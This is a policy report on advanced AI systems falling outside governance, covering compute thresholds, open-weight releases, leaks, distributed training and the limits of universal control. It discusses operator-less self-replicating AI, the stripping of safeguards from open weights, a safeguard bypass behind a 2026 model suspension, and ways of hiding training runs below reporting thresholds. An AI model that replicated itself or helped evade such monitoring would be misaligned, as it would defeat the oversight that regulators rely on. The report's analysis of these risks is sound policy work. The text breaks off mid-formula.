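# Advanced AI systems outside effective governance, and what follows for regimes that assume universal control

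## What it means for an AI system to lie outside governance

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) defines AI governance roughly as the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that shape how people research, build, deploy and use artificial intelligence. The authorities it considers include national governments, coalitions of states, standard-setting bodies and decision-makers inside AI companies. Much of the field's work concerns advanced AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build.

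Many proposals for governing advanced AI systems assume, sometimes without saying so, that some authority, or several acting together, can reach every system above a certain level of capability. A system that no authority can reach lies outside governance, and these proposals have no plan for it. How a system might end up outside governance depends on what an AI model is and where it runs.

### Where an authority can act

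A current AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, computers run enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjust the weights a little each time, until the outputs become useful. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, and engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model, usually takes far less computation.

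Running the model is called inference, and it is separate from training. Chips apply the model's weights to an input to produce an answer. A single inference takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but Sastry and colleagues think inference in total uses most of the world's AI computing power because so many people run models at once.

Training an advanced AI system needs an industrial facility, but the result is a file. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run, copy or fine-tune the model without the data centre that produced it. For the largest models, enough hardware can still mean a rack of expensive chips.

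An authority can step in at several points along this path. It can start with chips, because a few companies dominate their design and manufacture. The United States, for example, restricted chip sales to China in October 2022. Data centres use a lot of power and are hard to hide. Many belong to cloud companies, which rent out computing power and can check who their customers are. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that business.

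Governments can also put duties on the developer. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required American companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models that learn mainly from biological sequences. Such rules apply above a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation.

The developer later releases the model, either by selling access to it on the developer's own servers or by making it an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. After release, an authority can still act on hosting, by pressuring whoever runs the model, and on use, by punishing people who use it to commit fraud or break into networks.

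Some of these stages are much easier to govern than others. Sastry and colleagues favour regulating computing hardware because it is a physical product with a concentrated supply chain, so officials can find it, count it and deny people access to it. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to share, and one person's copy does not use up another's. A stage that only a few actors control is a chokepoint, and most chokepoints in AI come before a model is released. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that some specialised models could be dangerous yet use too little computation for hardware rules to catch.

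### Seeing, setting rules and enforcing them

To govern an AI system effectively, an authority must be able to learn what the system does, set rules for it, and enforce those rules when somebody would rather ignore them. Setting rules in practice requires jurisdiction over a person or company that could obey them. Sastry and colleagues list three similar abilities: visibility, allocation and enforcement. By allocation they mean influence over which systems get built, when and by whom.

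An institution often has some of the three abilities without the others. For example, a parliament can write rules for a company whose computers no inspector has examined, and an intelligence agency can closely follow a foreign laboratory without having any say in what it builds. In this report, monitoring means gaining information about a system or its effects, with or without any power over it. Control means the power to prevent, change or stop what the system does.

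The technical literature tends to treat monitoring an AI system and intervening in it as a single capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, describes them as the two parts of control, in the engineer's sense of a feedback loop. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes halting it. This is sensible for an engineer who can both monitor a system and shut it down, but a government whose powers end at its border may only be able to monitor it. *The Two Boundaries* (2026), a paper on controlling the actions of AI agents, similarly argues that observability is not governance.

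According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), existing regulation assumes that companies can supervise their automated systems and intervene in them, which requires them to know how and why a system is acting. Without that knowledge, the paper warns, companies can appear to comply while having little substantive control.

Crossing the two questions, whether an authority can see a system and whether it can stop it, gives four cases.

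| Case | A plain example | What the authority lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Seen and stoppable | A chatbot that a company runs on its own servers, in a country whose government can give it orders | Perhaps nothing, if it also has a suitable rule |
| Seen but not stoppable | An open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded | Any way to recall the copies |
| Stoppable if found, but unseen | A powerful model that a company uses only internally and has told no regulator about | Information |
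| Neither seen nor stoppable | A stolen copy on private machines in a country that refuses to cooperate | Information and power |

In June 2026, two Anthropic models provided a fairly clear example of AI systems that a government could see and stop. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government letter on 12 June ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Happy Mag's *Anthropic's most powerful AI is back after an 18-day shutdown* reports that the shutdown was so broad because there was no quick way to check the nationality of millions of users, and dates Fable 5's return to 1 July.

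This was possible because the weights sat on servers that Anthropic, or cloud companies working with it, could switch off. The government's knowledge of the system was much weaker than its power over it. Anthropic understood the concern to be a method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and reported that the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor software flaws that were already known. The rule came from export-control law and was not an obvious fit. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in how the United States uses such controls.

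*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists what a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights: the ability to decide who gets access, monitor use and roll the model back. The framework partly reflects a developer's perspective, since Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind it, publishes open-weight models itself. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one because they have the weights. But nobody can see most of what people do with the model after downloading it.

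To govern a model that a company keeps for internal use, an authority mostly needs information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for secure infrastructure to inform outside authorities of internal deployments above regulatory thresholds, which suggests that authorities mostly don't know about these deployments now. Once a regulator finds out, enforcement is fairly ordinary because the company has an address, directors and assets that a court can reach.

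Information helps less with the stolen copy abroad. Better monitoring can reveal the system, but it doesn't make the system easier to stop unless it also identifies a host or owner whom some authority can compel. Knowing about the system is still useful, for instance for warning its likely targets, but a regime that promised to stop it would have failed.

### Five ways to fall outside

A system can end up beyond effective governance by at least five routes.

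- Someone publishes the weights. This is usually the developer, acting openly and often with good reasons.
- Someone steals or leaks them. Meta's Llama-1 model leaked to the internet within days of its debut in March 2023, a case that Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *The AI power paradox*, an essay by a political-risk consultant and the then head of the company Inflection AI, cite to show how easily models spread. A thief who keeps the file private is harder to notice than one who posts it.
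- A developer trains a model in secret, or in a way that slips past whatever the authorities are watching. A state that wants to restrain AI must be able to monitor training inside its own borders, as *The Closing Window* (2026) points out, and it can lose that ability.
- The system belongs to a state or body that the rules exempt or cannot compel, such as a military programme or a foreign government. Nothing about it need be secret.
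- The system runs without an operator. The usual worry here is self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other machines and goes on running there.

Only the system with no operator resembles what safety researchers call loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define that as a scenario in which AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control", with no clear path to regaining it. Falling outside governance is a weaker condition. A ministry that runs an exempt system, or a gang that runs a stolen one, may have excellent control over the system even though nobody controls the ministry or the gang. A program with no operator may also still be controllable. It might be running on a rented server, where the hosting company could delete it within hours if someone told the company where to find it.

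AI systems can lie outside governance to different degrees. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that even loss of control in the strict sense comes in degrees rather than happening at a single threshold. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its incident response scheme on the difference between cases where regaining control would be extremely costly and cases where it would be impossible. The other routes out of governance also vary by degree. Tse and colleagues describe openness as a spectrum that depends on what a developer releases and under which licence. They also expect misuse of the very largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and skill. An authority that cannot recall the weights may therefore still have some control over the machines big enough to run them.

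Control through hosting tends to weaken with time. Three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source teams had matched its performance with models less than one-sixtieth of its size, according to Bremmer and Suleyman. A capability that needs a data centre this year may need only a single rented machine a few years later, which would remove hosting as a chokepoint.

A system can also fall outside governance because a rule doesn't keep up with the technology. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* gives an example from the 1990s, when American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips kept getting faster, so officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, and it still became steadily less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries. The institute calls this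 "governance misspecification", meaning that a law regulates a measurable proxy that stops matching what the law is meant to control. A compute threshold for AI training has the same weakness, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same computation.

Bringing a system under governance is harder than letting it out, and may be impossible once its weights are published. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but as Tse and colleagues stress, nobody can make the model closed again. A company that hosts a model can fix a flaw for all its users at once, whereas a fix for an open-weight model works only where people choose to install it. By contrast, a legislature could in principle remove a military programme's exemption next year.

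### What it looks like to assume universal control

Universal control is the assumption that a regime can prevent, change or stop every system above some level of capability. Bremmer and Suleyman come unusually close to stating this assumption in their principle that AI governance must be "impermeable". In *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), the short version of their argument, they reason that AI spreads so easily that a single defection from the regime could let a dangerous model escape. They conclude that the regime should be easy to join and that leaving it should have serious consequences.

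Their longer essay contrasts AI with climate change, where every country's cuts add to the total and partial participation still does some good. AI safety, on their account, depends on the worst-governed country, company or technology, because one "breakout" model is enough to cause havoc. They conclude that governance "can have no gaps" and must cover the whole globe and the entire supply chain, from chip manufacture through data collection and training to the final user. They propose at least three institutions, all of which would have to operate universally: a scientific body modelled on the UN's climate panel, an arrangement between the great powers that borrows from arms control, and a "Geotechnology Stability Board" to respond to crises. If someone uploads an extremely dangerous model, the board must have the authority and the ability to take it down, or to direct national authorities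 to do so.

The ability to control a model is hard to secure because removing its file from a website, though easy, does nothing about the copies people have already made. Bremmer and Suleyman write that even governments that succeed in controlling the materials for building advanced models can do little to stop those models spreading after training, when they need far fewer chips to run. The regime they propose therefore needs a power that, by their own account, governments mostly lack once a model is out. Their proposal could be read as less demanding, since in one place they ask only for governance that is "as impermeable as possible", and a board that reacts to crises makes sense only if some will occur. But they also say there is little use in regulating AI in some countries while it goes unregulated in others, and by that standard a regime would need close to full coverage.

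Whether a regime must cover every system depends on how the risk of harm changes with the number left outside. Suppose n systems lie outside the regime and each independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent, a figure made up for illustration, the chance is about 63 per cent with a hundred systems outside, about 10 per cent with ten, and 1 per cent with one. Although a single system is enough to cause a catastrophe, a regime that brings ninety of the hundred under control removes most of the danger. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves expect most released models to be safe, which fits a small p better than a large one.

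The calculation probably overstates how well partial coverage works, because it assumes that the systems outside governance are a random sample. A developer who wants to build something the rules forbid has a reason to move to where they do not apply, so closing nine gaps out of ten could send the most dangerous projects through the tenth. Copying makes this worse, since a model finished in one lax country can be running in fifty others within days.

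## Arguments that no regime can control every advanced system

Bremmer and Suleyman treat the danger of a single ungoverned system as a reason to build a regime without gaps. Other writers conclude from much the same facts that nobody can build such a regime. Their arguments rest on different premises, and some rule out only certain kinds of regime.

### Falling costs and the spread of capabilities

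The diffusion argument is about the falling price of training. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The price fell because chips did more computation per dollar and better algorithms needed less computation for the same result.

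Pilz and colleagues use a simple model of how money becomes AI performance. A developer spends i dollars. Hardware turns the money into an amount of computation, b = f_h(i), and algorithms turn the computation into performance, p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve over time, so the same money buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect, and any fixed level of performance needs less money each year, which they call the access effect.

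Suppose a model gains Capability X once it passes a certain level of performance. At first, nobody can afford to reach that level. After one round of improvements, the largest investor can. After another, a company with a moderate budget can, and eventually an individual can too. By then, the largest investor has moved far beyond X.

The argument from falling costs against universal control needs three premises: the cost of reaching any fixed capability keeps falling, more developers can reach it as the cost falls, and past some number an authority cannot supervise them all. If all three hold, a regime that promises to control every system above a fixed level will eventually fail. Pilz and colleagues come close to this conclusion. They think a coordinated pause probably works only while few developers have the capability in question. A long pause would need global coordination and strict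 oversight of computing, and even then full control "may remain an elusive goal". If the leading developers rightly judged some kind of model uncontrollable and refused to deploy it, others could still build it as costs fell.

The premise about numbers is the least secure of the three. Governments license millions of drivers, so a large number of developers does not by itself make control impossible. But a training run that fits on a few private machines is easier to hide than a car. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also object to the intrusion, calling capability rules that extend to individual citizens impractical and undesirable.

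The model makes three simplifying assumptions, each of which Pilz and colleagues relax. The first is that developers' spending stays constant, but AI companies' investment in computation rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest investors. The second is that developers share improvements equally, but leading companies keep their best algorithms and custom chips to themselves. Both facts widen the leaders' advantage. A leader's extra spending does not keep X out of other people's reach, though secrecy about algorithms does slow them down. The third assumption is that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. Without it, diffusion is much faster, because anyone who downloads or steals a leader's weights skips the cost of training.

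The usual reply is that the most capable systems are still concentrated in a few companies, so a government that watches those companies will probably learn of most new dangers early. It can then prepare defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, during what Pilz and colleagues call a critical period, the time between a dangerous capability's discovery and its spread to malicious or careless users. This is a good reply for general-purpose models but a weaker one for specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year, and Pilz and colleagues worry that similar tools could help in developing biological weapons.

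A regime can also limit how many systems it must control by moving its threshold as the most capable models improve. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. A threshold fixed at GPT-3's level would cover all of those models and every later one above that level. Bernardi and colleagues think a rule covering only the few most capable models of the day may remain feasible, but only alongside measures that reduce the harm from models below the threshold.

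Whether a relative rule is enough depends on whether older capabilities stay dangerous. In computer security they may not, if defenders with stronger models find and fix the flaws that weaker models could exploit. Biology looks worse because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, even defenders with a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a somewhat weaker one. In a field like that, a dangerous capability is as dangerous when the hundredth developer reaches it as when the first did.

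### The SHADOW account of proliferation

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge master's dissertation by Kembery (2024), argues that current governance depends on a "Big Compute" paradigm. In this paradigm, only a few developers can afford advanced models, the computation used in training gives early warning of what a model can do, and the chips are physical objects that officials can track. Kembery argues that five developments weaken these conditions, which he labels SHADOW (small, hidden, augmented, decentralised and open-weight).

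| Pathway | What happens | What the regulator can see | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Better methods fit a dangerous capability into a model that needs little computation | Training runs fall below reporting thresholds | Supervise a much larger number of developers, or give up on some |
| Hidden | A model falls below the threshold, its developer fails to report it, or it sits abroad | Perhaps not even that the model exists | Act normally at home once the model comes to light, but do little abroad |
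| Augmented | Users draw new abilities out of a finished model by prompting or fine-tuning | Training computation, which now understates capability | Little, once the technique is on the internet |
| Decentralised | Developers train on scattered machines instead of in one data centre | No single large site or cloud customer | Pursue many owners, possibly in several countries |
| Open-weight | A developer publishes the weights | The model, but not most of its users | Restrict future releases, but not recall this one |

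Augmentation is probably the hardest pathway for compute thresholds to cover. Kembery cites research that found gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training computation, at less than 1 per cent of the cost. If those gains held generally, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the 10²⁶ threshold in the 2023 American executive order, could perform like one trained with between 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁶. Kembery suggests thinking of a high-water mark instead of a frontier, because any model below it, including an old one, may become dangerous when somebody finds a new technique.

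In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish between a developer that spreads one training run over several clusters of chips and a community that pools machines its members own. They warn that such methods could make training harder to detect and shut down. An authority has more power over the developer, though, because a company that trains across five sites still has directors who must answer a court order, while a volunteer network may have nobody in charge. Kembery gives the example of DiPaCo, a modular design from Google DeepMind, where stopping an unwilling network could mean acting against 256 entities in different places.

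The pathways also reinforce one another. Small models can run on weak, scattered hardware, and people can augment models whose weights have been published. Kembery describes an extreme case in which governing AI would mean regulating almost every device with the computing power of a smartphone.

He does not claim that this world has arrived, and he acknowledges gaps in his case. When he wrote in mid-2024, the decentralised marketplace Akash offered 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. The capabilities of small models might reach a limit. A regulator would probably notice a hidden model that many people used. The dissertation therefore shows several ways control could fail, but does not show how likely any of them is.

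Kembery also rejects the strongest version of his own conclusion. He quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in half a decade, but finds this too deterministic. He argues that if dangerous capabilities spread without safeguards, it will be because many developers and members of the public made particular decisions, and they could decide differently. That is a reason to try to influence them, but a regime of universal control works only if all of them decide well.

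### One failure among twenty developers

Suppose twenty developers have a dangerous capability, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance per year of publishing it, leaking it or having it stolen. Using the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ from the previous section, the chance of at least one such failure is about 64 per cent in one year and more than 99 per cent over five years.

The weakest-link argument assumes that one release is enough to put a system beyond control, because nobody can recall the copies, and that every developer carries some risk of a release each year. With enough developers and enough years, a release becomes nearly certain even if each developer is fairly careful. If there are twenty developers, each would have to reduce its own yearly risk to about half a per cent to keep the group's below 10 per cent.

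The 5 per cent figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on the other assumptions. The table shows how the result changes when each one is varied separately.

| Assumption about the twenty developers | Chance of at least one release or loss in a year |
|---|---|
| Each has an independent 5% risk | 64% |
| Same average risk, but nineteen have 1% and one has 81% | 84% |
| Same average risk, but most failures fall in shared bad years | 26% |
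| A common rule cuts everyone's risk to 1% | 18% |
| The rule binds nineteen, and the other stays at 5% | 22% |
| The rule binds nineteen, and the other has a 50% risk | 59% |

Correlation concentrates failures in the same years. If, in one year out of ten, somebody discovers a flaw in software that all the developers use, raising each one's risk to 41 per cent, and the risk is 1 per cent in other years, the average is still 5 per cent. The chance of at least one failure in a year falls to 26 per cent because the failures arrive together, about eight of them in a bad year. This reduces the danger if a single release does all the damage, and increases it if authorities can cope with one release but not with eight at once.

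Common rules help if they cover the developers who pose the most risk. Cutting every developer's risk to 1 per cent lowers the group's combined yearly risk from 64 to 18 per cent, and one ordinary hold-out hardly changes that. A reckless hold-out would undo most of the gain, as would a company that publishes weights on principle. Bremmer and Suleyman's fear of the worst-governed country assumes that the hold-outs will be reckless. They may be right if the most dangerous projects move to wherever the rules are weakest.

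Even a regime that eventually fails can give people time to prepare. If the annual chance of a release is 64 per cent, the first release comes after about a year and a half on average, compared with five and a half years if the chance is 18 per cent. Four extra years could greatly help people who are patching software or building up vaccine production, provided they use them.

The argument also does not prove that failure is inevitable, although people sometimes present it that way. A constant yearly risk, however small, eventually leads to failure, but a risk that shrinks quickly enough may never do so. If the group's risk began at 18 per cent and halved every year, the chance of a release ever happening would level off at about 32 per cent. But diffusion raises the group's risk by adding developers. If each developer had a 5 per cent risk per year, forty developers would have an 87 per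 cent chance of at least one failure in a year.

### Mueller's claim that AI is only computing

In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, doubts that AI is a separate thing that anyone could govern.

1. What people call AI is a varied collection of applications, which depend on computing devices, networks, data and software.
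2. No clear line separates these applications from the rest of computing.
3. An authority that wants to control AI capabilities must therefore control all four components.
4. No state has supreme authority over all four, and states compete with each other for power.

Universal control of AI is out of reach, and attempts at it would concentrate a great deal of power. Mueller adds that they would also harm free expression, competition and innovation. In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, a later version of the argument, he maps five proposals for governing AI onto the four components and concludes that governing AI "means total control of distributed computing". He would rather regulate particular applications of machine learning.

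The second premise is doubtful for the training of very large models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI through hardware. One recognises AI training from signals such as power draw, network traffic and chip activity. Classifiers of this kind have reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, so they seem able to tell AI from other computing, at least when the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work, and electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation.

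It also does not follow that governing advanced AI requires "total control" of computing. A government can restrict exports of the most advanced chips without restricting laptops. *What role can compute play in AI governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, notes that agreements may also be easier to reach with the handful of companies that supply such chips. As long as advanced training still needs those chips, an authority can do a lot without governing all computing.

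Mueller's argument is stronger once a model is finished and its weights can be copied over ordinary networks. An authority would then have to inspect computing in general to stop every copy. His claim therefore grows stronger as models spread, and it ends up close to Kembery's world in which smartphones are regulated.

His political argument doesn't depend on any of this. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI. *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), from Mueller's research group, the Internet Governance Project, replied, in a passage the group had already published in the journal *Telecommunications Policy*, that a moratorium would need every government and every firm in the industry to comply, and that each would have a strong incentive to defect. Even if the others could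 reliably detect a defection, they would have no means of enforcing the pause on a sufficiently large and powerful state, so better monitoring doesn't answer the objection.

In its post, Anthropic promises research on the systems that a credible pause would require. The Internet Governance Project thinks this misjudges the difficulty. Its members tried to set up a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and they found that everyone knew what needed doing but rival states would not commit to it.

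The best available reply is that arms-control verification has never achieved perfect enforcement. Ansari proposes hardware that reveals tampering rather than preventing it, and compares this with International Atomic Energy Agency inspections. Evidence of a breach gives other states time to respond, though it does not stop the breach, and the risk of detection may deter a government that would rather cheat unnoticed. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become sufficiently widespread. Meanwhile, the concentration of chip manufacturing that makes the approach practical may be ending.

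This dispute stems from a disagreement about the danger. The Internet Governance Project rejects the claim that self-improving AI software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If it is right, leaving some advanced systems uncontrolled is tolerable, and rules for particular applications may be enough. Such rules suit a bank that uses AI to approve loans, but they do much less to constrain someone who intends to break the law or a system with no operator.

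### Operators who do not want control

Much technical research on AI safety assumes that whoever runs a model wants to keep it under control. Its methods include logging what an AI agent does, having a second model review the agent's actions, and testing the agent for signs of deception. A company can build these into its own service, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without them.

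Some people in the field conclude that there is no plan for losing control of an open-weight model. Some safeguards work only if the operator applies them, and once a capable model's weights are public, anyone with the hardware can be its operator. Among so many operators, some will be careless and a few will want to cause as much harm as possible. In April 2023 an anonymous developer gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. It did no serious damage, but the attempt suggests that someone will try almost anything a model makes possible.

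Bernardi and colleagues note that the French company Mistral has released some model weights without safeguards so that users could test and refine moderation themselves. They add that when a developer does include safeguards, a small team with access to the weights can often remove them cheaply. If some countries made safeguards compulsory, others would probably remain more permissive.

People who worry less about open models usually expect the leading companies to meet any serious danger first, in unreleased models, leaving time to stop the release of anything similar. For that to work, a company must notice the danger and report it, even if the report hurts its business. Researchers must agree that the evidence is serious, though they have no accepted standard for deciding. Other developers must then stop publishing, or governments must make them stop, before an equivalent open model appears.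 The time available depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. A ban that came too late would have to cover possession of the weights, and would probably be hard to enforce, since decades of copyright enforcement have not eliminated film piracy.

One reply is that safety researchers have chosen a tractable problem. Anyone who designs a safeguard has to assume an operator willing to use it, but can still believe that other operators are unwilling. This is fair to the researchers, but it doesn't address the systems whose operators won't use safeguards.

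A stronger reply is that careful developers could use powerful, well-controlled models to defend against weaker, uncontrolled ones. Pilz and colleagues take this seriously but give reasons it might fail. Leading developers have a large advantage over an individual but a smaller one over an authoritarian state. Defensive systems may need permission to act inside sensitive networks without waiting for a human. If the strongest models are hard to control, nobody can safely rely on them for defence. A leading developer that slows down to make its models safe also gives up some of its lead.

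The phrase "no plan" is too strong if a plan can include reducing the damage an uncontrolled model does. Stricter checks on laboratory equipment or better-protected power grids help limit that damage no matter who runs the model. But these measures don't control the model, and the argument seems right about that. Research that makes a willing operator's model safer cannot produce universal control either, because unwilling operators can ignore it.

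### How fast and how far

All of these arguments become stronger as capabilities spread, but none of them establishes how fast that will happen. If a capability costs C to train today, and the cost halves every h years, a group with a budget of B can afford it after h × log₂(C/B) years. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, so a group with $100,000 would need the cost to fall a thousandfold, which takes about ten halvings. That would take five years if the cost halved every six months, and twenty if it halved every two years.

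AI chips have taken about two years to double in performance per dollar, according to Pilz and colleagues. In the slow case, where only hardware improves, the cost of training a given model therefore halves about every two years. Any faster decline depends on algorithmic progress, for which estimates vary widely. The rate of decline matters much more than the starting cost, because a model that costs ten times as much to train needs only three or four more halvings before the same group can afford it.

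The formula also leaves out obstacles other than money. Training a large model takes skilled engineers as well as chips, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge, and good data may become scarce. They also describe performance ceilings, beyond which a better model is no more useful for a given task. A ceiling lets everyone else catch up with the leaders, so defenders lose the advantage of having stronger models. Models must be tested to find out whether the capabilities that could cause a catastrophe lie below such a ceiling, or within reach of a cheap machine, because neither follows from the premises above.

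*The Closing Window* names the spread of hardware, algorithmic progress and the release of catastrophically dangerous models as likely ways to lose the ability to restrain AI. It also warns that nobody may be able to tell when the point of no return arrives, an uncertainty that is itself a problem for governments. It advises acting early, arguing that keeping the option of restraint open requires relatively little sacrifice now. Someone who shares Mueller's doubts about the danger, or his worries about concentrated power, would consider that sacrifice much greater.

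## Could a frontier model be trained without regulators noticing?

A developer who wanted to train a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) in secret would first have to hide the electricity use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of AI computing power, at about 130 megawatts. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the largest training runs took well over 100 megawatts, roughly enough to supply 80,000 households. A site like that needs large buildings and usually a grid connection, and it gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect. The reactors on some aircraft carriers could power such a site off the grid, but few developers have access to those reactors.

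Smaller sites are much harder to spot. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a facility with 1,000 H100s draws about 1 megawatt, and an outside observer could not distinguish it by its power use. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than a tenth of a megawatt, and power companies see similar demand from large hospitals and refrigerated warehouses. A utility would certainly notice a 10-megawatt site, but several hundred ordinary data centres are on that scale.

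Noticing a building is also easier than knowing what its computers are doing. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the problem with a meter outside the chips and an operator who tries to conceal the training, but it uses simulated power data because real data were not available.

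Regulators mostly rely on developers to report their own computation. Ansari found this arrangement in the European Union, the United States and Britain. None of the three has an independent technical way to verify the figures or confirm that developers have disclosed every run. If a developer stayed silent, regulators would therefore depend on journalists, satellite analysts or the developer's employees to notice the run.

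### What distributed training changes

In ordinary large-scale training, many copies of a model train on different parts of the data and constantly synchronise what they have learned. This takes links of 400 gigabits per second or more, which is one reason developers put all the chips in one place. Newer methods, such as the DiLoCo family, let each copy train alone for H steps before the copies average their changes, which cuts the traffic by a factor of H. Kryś and colleagues report reductions of up to about 500 times, enough in principle to train over ordinary internet connections.

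Here, "distributed training" means a single developer's run across several sites, and "decentralised training" means a community's run on pooled machines. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several sites, and other large companies have good reason to do the same because it is hard to get enough power in one place. An example of decentralised training is INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained on machines on different continents.

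Decentralised training was still far behind the frontier in 2025. The start-ups working on it had raised about $145 million, and their models had around 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) and scored worse than other models of that size. No training protocol was yet fully decentralised. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026), a later paper from a start-up, reports simulations of a small text model in which quality dropped sharply once fewer than about 60 per cent of the participants' updates arrived on time.

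Secret training is mostly a concern with distributed runs, in which a company quietly spreads its own training over many sites. These are much harder to detect than decentralised runs, which may be harder to stop but can hardly be secret when they recruit strangers over the internet. Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a run between cloud providers so that no single provider sees a reportable amount. Providers would have to share information to detect this. Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

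### Rahman's simulation

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to work out whether a hidden training run is feasible. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strict limits on AI development. He tests a rule from a proposed treaty that would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which is much stricter than any existing law.

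The simulated developer keeps every site at or below that limit and connects the sites with consumer-grade internet at 100 megabits per second. The authorities are searching with satellite images, power and traffic monitoring, and physical inspections. The developer has plenty of money and 740 days. At the power figures above, one such site would draw about 21 kilowatts, roughly as much as 17 households.

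Splitting a run up wastes computation, and Rahman's model accounts for the waste in two steps:

C_local = C_throughput × η

C_quality = C_local × χ

C_throughput is the number of operations the chips perform. The factor η, between 0 and 1, is the share of those operations that remains useful after losses from the copies drifting apart and from compressing the messages between them. χ is a penalty for training a model of the wrong size. Each small site has limited memory, so the model is too small for the amount of training it gets. C_quality is the computation that a single well-planned data centre would need to produce an equally good model.

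| Computation to match, in operations | Sites | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, the proposed treaty's limit | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵, the EU AI Act's threshold | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵, estimated for GPT-4 | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵, estimated for GPT-5 | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
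| 10²⁶, the threshold in California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold and can produce models as capable as the current frontier. The table supports the claim about thresholds much better than the claim about the frontier. In the last row, the chips perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations to produce a model that a normal data centre could match with 2.1 × 10²⁵. Raising the cost from $441 million to $3.8 billion less than doubles the quality-adjusted figure. Rahman thinks that figure underrates models trained on moderately more data than is ideal for their size, which companies often build on purpose because small models are cheaper to run. But the model in the last row has 51 times the ideal ratio of data to size, which is far more than a moderate excess.

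The two years also need some explaining. A long training run can be overtaken by one that starts later with better chips, better software and more money, so Rahman limits its length to

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

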